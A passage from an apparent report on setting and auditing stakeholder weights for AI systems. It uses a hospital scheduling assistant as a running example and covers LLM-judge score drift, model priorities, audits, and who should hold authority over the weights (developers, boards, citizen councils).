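For the good and middling plans, the variance in scores between rewordings rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.10 with eight. Scoring identical text repeatedly with eight travellers produced a variance of only 0.42. In one plan for three people, changing the order of the travellers raised Gemini-3-Flash's score from 3.5 to 5.5. Scores for poor plans became more stable as groups grew, probably because they were already near the bottom of the scale.

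To isolate the weights, the researchers asked Gemini-3-Flash to give each traveller a weight and a satisfaction score, then calculated the weighted sum themselves. The table shows one reworded plan for five people. The last column is the change in weight multiplied by satisfaction, calculated before rounding.

| Traveller | Average weight | Weight this time | Satisfaction | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
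| 1 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 8 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 8 | −0.32 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 2 | +0.10 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 6 | −0.33 |

When the model moved weight from satisfied travellers to dissatisfied ones, the plan's score fell by 0.69 points. With eight travellers, such shifts in score averaged 14% of the scores' standard deviation, and their range reached 81%. With two travellers, the average was 3% and the range reached 18%.

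These numbers come from one judge, and the drift explained only 2% to 7% of the total variance in scores. Most of the inconsistency had other sources, mainly the judge rating the same traveller's satisfaction differently. The drift matters most when two plans have similar scores.

### Why fixing the weights helps

Zheng and colleagues write the judge's score as

sum of (w_i + drift in weight i) × (u_i + error in utility i) + other error.

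Weights that add up to 1 can only drift by moving from one party to another. If everyone is equally satisfied, this has no effect on the score. Otherwise, when all n weights drift by similar amounts, the drift adds a variance of

n²/(n − 1) × (variance of each weight) × (variance of utilities across parties).

Suppose each of the hospital's four weights drifts with a standard deviation of 0.05. The parties disagree more about policy A than about policy B, so A's score has a standard deviation of about 0.026 and B's about 0.013. With half the weight on patients, A scores 0.05 higher on average. If the variations in the two scores are independent and normally distributed, the judge will score B higher about 4% of the time.

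Larger groups were probably affected more because some of their members were much less satisfied than others, not because of the larger n in the formula. Each weight varied by about 5% of its size with two travellers and 11% with eight, but the average weight fell from 1/2 to 1/8, so the absolute variation roughly halved. This decrease more than cancels the effect of the larger n.

The method in this study generates several plans for each request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Drift can distort this training because a small random shift in a score can move a plan to the wrong side of that average. Scoring each plan many times and averaging the results would remove the random part, but the scores would still reflect the judge's average weights, which may not be the ones the designer wanted.

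The proposed remedy, DecomPR, calculates the weights from the request before the judge sees any plan and scores each traveller's satisfaction separately. When the researchers recalculated the earlier scores with fixed weights, the variance between rewordings rose only from 0.64 with two travellers to 0.75 with eight, compared with 0.61 to 0.96 when the judge chose the weights. Fixed equal weights did about as well, rising from 0.60 to 0.72, so the greater stability came from fixing the weights rather than from how they were chosen.

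They also trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with each type of score and tested it on 650 new tasks. The group utility score of its plans rose from 6.17 before training to 6.50 with an ordinary judge and 7.07 with DecomPR. Training with the ordinary judge lowered the model's fairness score from 48.1 to 46.4, while training with DecomPR raised it to 49.8. These results are encouraging, but the researchers didn't train a model with separate satisfaction scores and equal fixed weights, so the gains may owe more to the separate scoring, which also checked facts with software tools, than to DecomPR's particular weights.

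### What "expected sacrifice" assumes

DecomPR is meant to give more weight to people who sacrifice more by joining the group, measured by how much better a plan made for them alone would be. Measuring this directly would take a lot of computation, so Zheng and colleagues instead count each traveller's firm requirements, add a smaller amount for preferences and for conflicts with other travellers, and convert the totals into weights with an exponential formula.

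In their example, one traveller has four firm requirements and two preferences, another has only two preferences, and a third has two of each. The travellers' weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, respectively. Adding four firm requirements would raise the second traveller's weight to 0.42. Anyone who knew the formula would therefore have a reason to present preferences as requirements, and people who ask for little would receive less weight even if the trip mattered a great deal to them.

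Measuring the sacrifice directly would remove this incentive only if people couldn't exaggerate how good their ideal plan would be. It would also treat them as entitled to that ideal. In the hospital example, an insurer whose ideal is to pay for almost nothing makes a large sacrifice under any policy, but few people would think it deserves more weight for that reason. The hospital can instead fix its weights before scoring by entering the ones it has already chosen.

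### Priorities the model already has

Written instructions also have to work against the priorities a model has learned. Park found that instruction and feedback training moved a small Llama model from favouring shareholders to favouring customers, while its distance from equal weights stayed at about 0.3. On average, shareholders fell from about second out of five to third, and customers rose from about third to second. Employees also gained, and the pattern was similar in all eight business decisions.

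Park argues that companies can't always undo such priorities with better instructions. In a second experiment, models faced 20 business choices, such as whether to halt food production when contamination was rising but still below the legal limit. Where a model normally preferred the option closer to its developer's safety and honesty goals, Park added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis. The pressure changed the usual answer in 67% of cases for the Llama model before that training and in 9% after it. The figures were 25% for GPT-5 mini and 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

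Much of this resistance may be welcome, since many of the alternatives involved more risk or less honesty. It also doesn't show that stakeholder weights are equally hard to change. Park's formula gives a lower bound on how far a model must move from its defaults to produce a different result. Reversing one of the trained Llama model's choices required a distance of at least 0.58 on average, but making its stakeholder weights equal requires at least 0.045. The true distance could be larger, and Park didn't test whether instructions could move the model that far. A hospital would have to test this on the model it plans to use.

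### Checking a deployed system

An auditor can use the system's decisions to estimate the weights it applies. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) did this for criterion weights. They gave 50 medical dilemmas to 12 models and 25 doctors, labelled how each option affected four values such as patient autonomy and fairness, and fitted the weights that best explained the choices.

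Most models gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in about four fifths of the cases, even where the doctors were deeply divided. A hospital that uses one model applies the same priorities to everyone, while a patient who sees several doctors may hear different views.

For the scheduling assistant, the check could go as follows:

1. Write down the stated weights, the value of p, the scales for the utilities, any fixed limits, and how large a difference from the stated weights is acceptable.
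2. Prepare several hundred pairs of schedules in which the parties' gains and losses vary independently. Include many pairs that are close to a tie under the stated weights, and some in which one party does very badly.
3. Ask the assistant to choose a schedule from each pair. Separately, ask it to estimate each party's utility.
4. Fit the weights that best explain its choices and compare them with the stated weights.
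5. Repeat some pairs with the parties in a different order and the text reworded.
6. Change the stated weights and check that the fitted weights change to match.
7. Compare the results for each party and for subgroups within it. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a total.

Suppose the stated weights are 0.5 for patients, 0.25 for clinicians, 0.15 for managers and 0.1 for the insurer. The auditor fits the same logit model that a choice experiment uses and gets coefficients of 8, 4, 6 and 2. Dividing each coefficient by their total of 20 gives weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Managers count twice as much as the hospital intended, and the assistant will choose B by a margin of 0.06 when it should choose A by a margin of 0.04.

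The separate utility estimates help to explain why. If the assistant estimates that evening clinics are twice as hard on managers as they really are, the error may be in its information rather than its weights. If its estimates are accurate, it may be giving managers too much weight, or it may be using a lower p and protecting whoever is worst off. The pairs in which another party does very badly can distinguish these last two explanations, because an assistant with a low p will favour that party too, while one that gives managers too much weight won't.

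A small test can miss such differences. Chandak and colleagues detected unequal priorities in 10 of the 12 models but in only 11 of the 25 doctors, who answered each case once. The fitted weights also depend on how the cases are labelled. When other doctors relabelled the cases, two of them agreed on how an option affected a value only 59% of the time. The hospital should therefore have people from each party check the utilities used in the test.

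If the assistant keeps failing, the hospital can move the weighting into ordinary software. The model would estimate each party's utility, and the software would apply the weights and the rule exactly. The auditor could then concentrate on whether the estimates were accurate and stable. Either way, the hospital should repeat the check whenever the developer updates the model, because new training can change both the estimates and the priorities.

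## Who has the authority to set the weights

An auditor can establish that a scheduling assistant gives patients half the weight, as the hospital intended, but not that the hospital had the right to decide this. The case for treating weight-setting as chiefly a question of governance starts from this limitation.

### Where the chain of choices ends

Suppose managers ask why patients have a weight of 0.5. The hospital answers that a board member gave that figure in a swing-weighting exercise. The managers then ask why the hospital consulted that person, why it used those ranges and why it adds the parties' gains together. The hospital could put these questions to a larger group, but it would first have to choose the group and decide how to question its members and combine their answers. The managers could challenge those choices too.

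Baum (2024) points out in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that society's values can't settle such choices, because the choices determine what those values turn out to be. Another researcher named this the "democratic imposition problem", because even a democratic process needs someone to impose its first rules.

Voting on the rules doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the hospital votes on whether to give equal weight to each party, which leads to policy B, or to each person, which leads to policy A. If each party has one vote, the clinicians, managers and insurer outvote the patients 3 to 1 and choose equal weight per party. If each person has one vote, the 9,000 patients win 9 to 1 and choose equal weight per person. Each rule wins when the votes are counted by that rule, and a further vote on how to count them would split the same way.

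In Ramanathan and Ganesh's method, group members weight each other, and the chain ends with weights that reproduce themselves. Both of the hospital's rules reproduce themselves, so the hospital can't use that property to choose between them.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against expecting a sufficiently capable AI to work out the right weights. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but it doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values.

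One might also defend a procedure by its results, for instance by claiming that large groups decide better than small ones. Baum argued in 2020 that this claim needs a standard for "better", and that using the group's own opinion as the standard is circular.

So the chain ends in someone's authority. That doesn't make the result arbitrary, since court rulings and hospital budgets also rest on someone's authority, and people can still give reasons for and against an authority. A board that answers to a regulator has a better claim to set the weights than a software engineer who enters a number in a settings file. The first authority also doesn't have to keep the power. The men who voted to enfranchise women gave up their monopoly on later votes, and a hospital board could likewise let a body that includes patients set the weights, but only if the board is willing.

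### What technique can settle

The board member who tried four methods of giving weights had the same authority each time, but dividing points led to B and swing weighting led to A. A hospital with every right to decide can still get the decision wrong by its own standards, and good technique helps prevent this.

Some disputes about weights are really about facts. With weights of 0.4 for patients, 0.2 for clinicians, 0.3 for managers and 0.1 for the insurer, B wins by 0.06. If a study of workloads found that evening clinics reduce managers' utility by 0.25 instead of 0.5, A would win by 0.015 with the same weights, and nobody would need a mandate to report the study's finding.

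Analysts can also find contradictions in people's answers, although someone still has to choose which answer to drop. They can prove which rules reward lying, and they can warn an authority when no rule can meet all its demands. For example, no rule can resist lying, treat all parties alike and give minorities the stronger form of proportional protection. Sensitivity tests show which disagreements over weights affect a decision, so the parties need an authority only when defensible weights lead to different decisions.

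Bachmann and colleagues add a way to measure whether taking part benefits a party. Under the participation requirement in social choice theory, nobody should get a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying silent. An auditor could run the assistant on 1,000 cases with and without the clinicians' stated preferences and count how often clinicians do worse when their preferences are included. The auditor could also compare the assistant's usual output with its output when it receives no preferences from anyone. If every party prefers the output produced without preferences, the consultation has made things worse.

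These measures detect failures that a test of equal treatment would miss, such as a system that ignores every party equally. Someone must still decide what failure rate is acceptable and which weights are defensible. That is a narrower job than choosing every weight from scratch, and people who disagree about the exact weights may be able to do it together.

### Who decides now

Developers set the stakeholder weights for the most widely used AI models. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose changes to its Model Spec and that staff from many departments approve the final text. Outsiders can send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many changes since the first version.

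The October 2026 version of the Model Spec keeps this arrangement. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Application developers direct the model within those boundaries, and users direct it within the developers' constraints. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it struck. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new text is similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

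The Model Spec resolves conflicts mainly by rank. If a hospital builds its assistant on an OpenAI model, OpenAI's firm rules come first, the hospital's instructions second and the patient's requests third. A hospital instruction to offer no evening appointments therefore overrides a patient's request for one, however much the patient would gain. Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain to the patient could outweigh the hospital's instruction.

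Clinicians and the insurer have no authority over the model unless they also give it instructions. Otherwise, they have to rely on the hospital to represent their interests, or on the document's general values. One of these is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of people affected by the model's work. The document also covers controlling and communicating side effects, which Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports is now a user-level principle, a default that OpenAI says explicit instructions can override.

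OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. When such a situation affects several parties, the model's judgement will implicitly assign them weights, which OpenAI's training will have shaped.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, which calls itself the "final authority on our vision for Claude". People outside the company and several Claude models contributed to it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that the constitution's content directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

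*One effort to safeguard humanity* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that more than a dozen outsiders reviewed Claude's constitution, including a California judge and a Vatican official. One reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic has been open that the document doesn't come from the people it governs, as a legal constitution would. Anthropic has also given up its copyright in the text, so a hospital could rewrite a copy and train its own model on it, though doing so wouldn't change Claude.

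Outsiders can therefore comment on both documents, adjust a model's behaviour within the limits the developer allows, or use a different model. Developers don't fully control their models' behaviour either. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic's internal think tank told a Harvard audience that he wouldn't claim Claude follows its constitution all the time.

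OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that society must answer the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. It also proposes that AI developers work together on common standards and suggests a measure those standards might use.

### What voters have told pollsters

Americans seem to want a larger role in decisions about AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI development. Half of the voters thought AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among 13 issues when they were asked which ones they cared about.

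The poll's sponsor, Who Decides, had an interest in the answer because the New York politician Alex Bores had just launched the non-profit to press for a public say in AI. If the question's wording offered a choice between the public and billionaires, few people would have chosen the billionaires. Dai thinks polls can show roughly how people feel but advises against trusting their results to more than one significant figure.

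Other surveys found broadly similar views. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) cites an early 2026 survey in which 65% of Americans, including a majority of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in August 2026, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

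People agree much less about who should act for them. An earlier Fox News poll found that men and voters aged 65 and over preferred that Congress take control of AI development, while women and younger voters preferred that the technology industry monitor the AI it builds. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or the industry. The polls are decent evidence that developers lack public consent to decide alone, but they don't establish who should decide instead.

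### Five possible authorities

The table compares five bodies that could set the weights for the hospital's scheduling assistant.

| Authority | Claim to decide | Relevant knowledge | Who might capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI developer | It built the model and answers for its safety | How the model behaves, but little about this hospital | Investors and large customers |
| The hospital board | The law makes it responsible for care | Local needs, staffing and costs | Managers, who prepare its papers |
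| The parties, by agreement | Everyone at the table consents | Their own gains and losses | Whoever can best afford to walk away |
| A legislature or regulator | Voters can remove the government | The law and common problems, but few local facts | Lobbyists and donors |
| A citizen panel | It resembles the people it serves | Members' experience and what they learn in briefings | Whoever writes the briefings and the options |

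The developer has the weakest claim to set stakeholder weights. Patients can't vote it out, and most will never know which company's model books their appointments. A developer that fixed one set of weights would repeat any mistake in every hospital that used its model. OpenAI gives another reason to limit the developer's role, saying that if it trained models to obey or refuse instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI's firm rules and chain of command already make some of these moral judgments, but a hospital can still set its own weights within them.

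Having the parties agree on the weights may be ideal for small disputes. However, parties with good alternatives can demand more, as the earlier bargaining example showed. An agreement also leaves out anyone who isn't part of the negotiation, such as the cleaners or next year's patients.

Legislatures can make decisions that bind everyone, but they work slowly and attract political spending. Frazier complains that Congress has repeatedly failed to legislate as AI has advanced. New York did pass an AI safety law, which Bores co-wrote. When Bores then ran for Congress, a political fund financed partly by OpenAI's president spent more than $7.6 million against him, while another, which had received $20 million from Anthropic, supported him. Gioino reports that outside spending on the race exceeded $40 million and that Bores lost. This doesn't prove the money decided the result, but AI companies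 on both sides evidently cared a great deal about who won.

Rose proposes that the public define values and priorities and that experts put them into practice. This division is hard to maintain for stakeholder weights. Suppose a panel gives patients a weight of 1/2 and the other parties 1/6 each, then leaves the technical details to experts. As before, a weighted sum leads to policy A, and a power mean with p = −1 leads to policy B. A panel that sets only the weights therefore leaves the choice between A and B to the experts, so it should see what each rule would do before it decides.

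Rose also argues that consultation builds trust, and reports that trust in Taiwan's government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as it introduced new ways for citizens to take part. Taiwan also had a change of government and the start of a pandemic in those years, so consultation alone can't explain the rise.

A hospital could divide this authority among several bodies. The legislature could set limits, such as maximum working hours and patients' right to urgent care. A panel of patients and staff could recommend weights within those limits. The board, with managers abstaining, could adopt them and be accountable for the results. The developer would have to disclose the model's defaults and make them adjustable. This arrangement leaves the choice of weights to the hospital, which knows the local facts and is legally responsible, and it prevents any party from making the final decision about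 its own weight.

### A council of 100

Frazier's June 2026 proposal would give a citizen council real power over AI developers without a law compelling them to obey it. The council would have 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three constitutions for AI models but wouldn't write any.

Developers and research organisations could submit constitutions, as could members of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would check the submissions for gaps and risks, and test models trained on each one. It could also recall the council and suggest amendments if AI capabilities outgrew a constitution. Otherwise the three constitutions would stay in force for two years, and the next council could keep, amend or replace them.

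A developer would have to train its model on one of the three to win federal contracts covered by the scheme. It could refuse and give up the contracts, but Frazier expects few developers to do so. Frazier also thinks large companies and non-profits would prefer models that meet the same standard.

The council would have a better claim than a developer's staff to speak for the public. But AI experts from government and industry would compile its training materials, so it would depend on them for much of what it knew. Few ordinary people could draft a full constitution and find 100,000 supporters, so companies might write most of the options. A purely random draw of only 100 members would also have about a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population.

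Letting developers choose among three constitutions can also let them decide the outcome. Suppose the council selects constitutions that give the hospital's patients weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the other parties share the rest equally. A wins only if patients have a weight above about 0.43, so a developer that prefers B can get it by picking the first constitution. Selecting a single constitution would prevent this, but it would also impose one view on everyone who buys to the federal standard.

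Frazier offers the plan as a sketch and accepts that the details may contain fatal flaws. The plan's most useful idea is probably using purchasing power. A group of hospitals could do the same on a smaller scale by refusing to buy any scheduling assistant whose weights they can't see or whose settings they can't change.

### Deciding at every stage

Frazier's council would act once every two years, on one kind of document. Bachmann and colleagues argue that people affected by an AI system should have a say throughout its development. They identify eight stages: authorising the use, collecting data, labelling it, choosing the model's architecture, setting training objectives, fine-tuning, deciding whether to deploy, and adjusting the system's behaviour in use.

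Parties may deserve different weights at different stages. In the hospital, patients might have the most say over whether the assistant may use their medical records, while clinicians might have more say over how to label an appointment as urgent. At the start, the parties could agree on standards the finished assistant must meet, such as a maximum number of delayed urgent referrals, and refuse to deploy it if it doesn't meet them.

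Bachmann and colleagues call the choice of weights at each stage a question of "meta-governance" and argue that people should answer it democratically, for instance through a deliberative council that takes advice from experts. They reason that developers can easily dismiss the public's wishes by calling a choice technical, so someone else needs the power to decide how much those wishes count.

But somebody would still have to choose the council's members, its experts and its voting rule. Bachmann and colleagues leave open who the stakeholders are and how to assess their relative importance, because the answers depend on the setting. Their framework is therefore most helpful for identifying decisions that developers now make alone. Opening all eight stages to everyone could also favour organisations with paid staff, since a patient with a job can't attend eight rounds of meetings. A hospital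 might do better to consult widely only at two or three stages where the parties' interests clearly differ.

### Changing what people want

Even a legitimate authority with an honest procedure can measure values that someone has tampered with. Baum's 2024 paper defines manipulation as any action that changes society's combined values so that the outcome suits whoever took the action. Lying about one's preferences is the example that most theorists have studied.

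In Baum's most extreme example, an AI follows the values of everyone now alive, and a person who wants it to adopt one ethical view could kill everyone who holds a different view. The AI would then correctly report that the survivors agree, so a system like this might even give people a reason to kill.

The paper sorts manipulations by when they happen and what they change. While designing a system, someone can give standing only to allies, ask loaded questions or draw group boundaries to suit one side. Once the system is running, someone can remove rivals or force them to adopt other values.

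The hospital faces milder versions of this problem. Suppose managers dislike evening clinics and put up posters saying that tired staff make more mistakes at night. Patients' honest estimate of what they would gain from A then falls from 0.4 to 0.25. With half the weight on patients and 1/6 on each of the other parties, A was ahead by 0.05 before the posters. B is now ahead by 0.025, although nobody has changed a weight or lied in the survey.

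Patients may also have learned to expect little. If a hospital has never offered evening appointments, patients who need them may no longer think of them as possible. Baum mentions earlier work on poor people who adapt to poverty by wanting less.

The incentive-compatible rules in earlier sections don't protect against this, because they make it safe for people to report what they want but don't affect how they came to want it. An authority also can't simply ban attempts to change people's minds, because some of them do good. If the posters are accurate, for example, patients are better informed. Baum counts teaching ethics as manipulation in this broad sense and thinks such teaching is generally good.

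Someone therefore has to judge which influences are acceptable, and Baum argues that this takes a separate ethical standard. That standard can't come from society's combined values, because it helps determine what those values are. The regress recurs here in a form that is harder to stop with better measurement.

Survey methods can still provide useful evidence. The hospital could run its survey before and after a campaign, tell some patients about both the benefits and the risks, and find out who paid for the information. It could then rely less on changes of mind that disappear once people hear the other side.

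### Doing without weights

Rights are the most attractive alternative to weights, and they work well as limits on what a system may do, but someone still has to decide where each limit lies. Suppose the hospital guarantees that no party's utility will fall below a certain level. If the level is 0.25, both policies are allowed and the hospital still needs a way to choose between them. If it is 0.35, policy A is forbidden because it leaves managers at 0.3, so the hospital ends up with B, just as it would if it gave managers a large weight. If it is 0.55, neither policy is allowed. Rights can also conflict, for instance when an emergency patient needs a nurse whose shift has ended.

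Vetoes let each party block a result it can't accept, but their effect depends on what happens after a veto. If the hospital already runs fixed daytime clinics, the clinicians, managers and insurer can veto a move to A. If it already runs evening clinics, the patients can veto a move to B. If a veto means going back to booking by telephone, which all four parties like less than either policy, nobody has a good reason to veto A or B, so vetoes don't settle the choice between them.

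Bachmann and colleagues suggest using the proportional veto core to rule out unacceptable options. Roughly, it lets a group block a share of the options in proportion to its share of the votes, so the votes act as stakeholder weights. With ten possible timetables, each of the hospital's parties could block two if every party had equal votes, but if every person had an equal vote, patients could block eight and clinicians none.

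Giving separate users separate systems avoids many conflicts. One patient can get reminders by text and another by telephone, because neither choice affects the other. OpenAI's Model Spec leaves many matters of style to each user for a similar reason. Developers should use separate systems wherever one person's choice has little effect on anyone else.

If each patient had a personal AI agent that requested appointments, the hospital would still need a rule for deciding between requests for the same nurse at the same time. Serving whoever asks first would favor patients with the fastest agents. A lottery would give everyone the same chance, which is equal weighting. The agents also could not decide among themselves how many evenings the nurses should work.

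Designers could also ignore what people want and build in a fixed ethical theory, such as maximising everyone's welfare. Baum notes that they would still have to decide whether future generations or animals count. If one person chose the theory alone, that person would be the only one with standing.

These alternatives can reduce the number of decisions that need weights, and some protections should never be part of a weighted sum. But whenever two permitted options help different people, choosing one puts some people's gains ahead of others', even if no one assigns explicit weights.

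### What to publish

Stating weights as numbers lets people see them and object. OpenAI judges its Model Spec by three criteria that suit a record of weights equally well. People should be able to predict a system's behaviour from the text and point to the relevant passage when the behaviour surprises them. They should also be able to design tests from the text, and to revise it without making it so changeable that nobody can rely on it.

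The hospital's published record might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Parties | Patients (including people on the waiting list), clinicians, managers and the insurer. Cleaners are not a party, but a limit on late shifts protects them. |
| Ground | The weights apply to interests. They reflect how much each party's range of outcomes matters, and no party has extra importance. |
| Weights and rule | 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, in a weighted sum. An appendix describes the outcomes that count as 0 and 1 for each party. |
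| Method | The board used swing weighting twice, two weeks apart, and checked the result against choices by 200 patients and staff. With the other weights in the same proportions, B wins if patients have less than 0.44. |
| Dissent | Managers proposed 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which would make B win by 0.06. |
| Owner | The hospital board, with managers abstaining. The chair answers questions. |
| Appeal | Anyone affected can appeal within 60 days to a panel that did not set the weights. |
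| Expiry date | One year after adoption, or sooner if the developer changes the model. |

The dissent entry should include the managers' figures and the decision those figures would produce, not just a note that some people disagreed. Readers can then see whether the objection would change the decision, and the next board has an alternative to test.

An appeals panel should distinguish between three kinds of complaint. A clinician who says the hospital has underestimated the strain of evening work is disputing a utility, and new evidence could settle that. A cleaner who wants to be a party is disputing standing, and a manager who wants 0.3 instead of 0.15 is disputing a weight. The panel should be able to order a correction in the first case. In the other two, it could require the board to reconsider and publish its reasons.

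An expiry date needs a rule for what happens if nobody agrees on new weights in time. When IMF members can't agree on new quotas, the old ones stay in force, which benefits countries whose shares would shrink. At the hospital, patients would gain from delay if the old weights continued automatically, and managers would gain from it if the hospital went back to equal weights per party, because B would then win. The rule in the record could instead be that the decision goes to the appeal panel after a month, so neither side could count on getting its preferred policy by refusing to agree.
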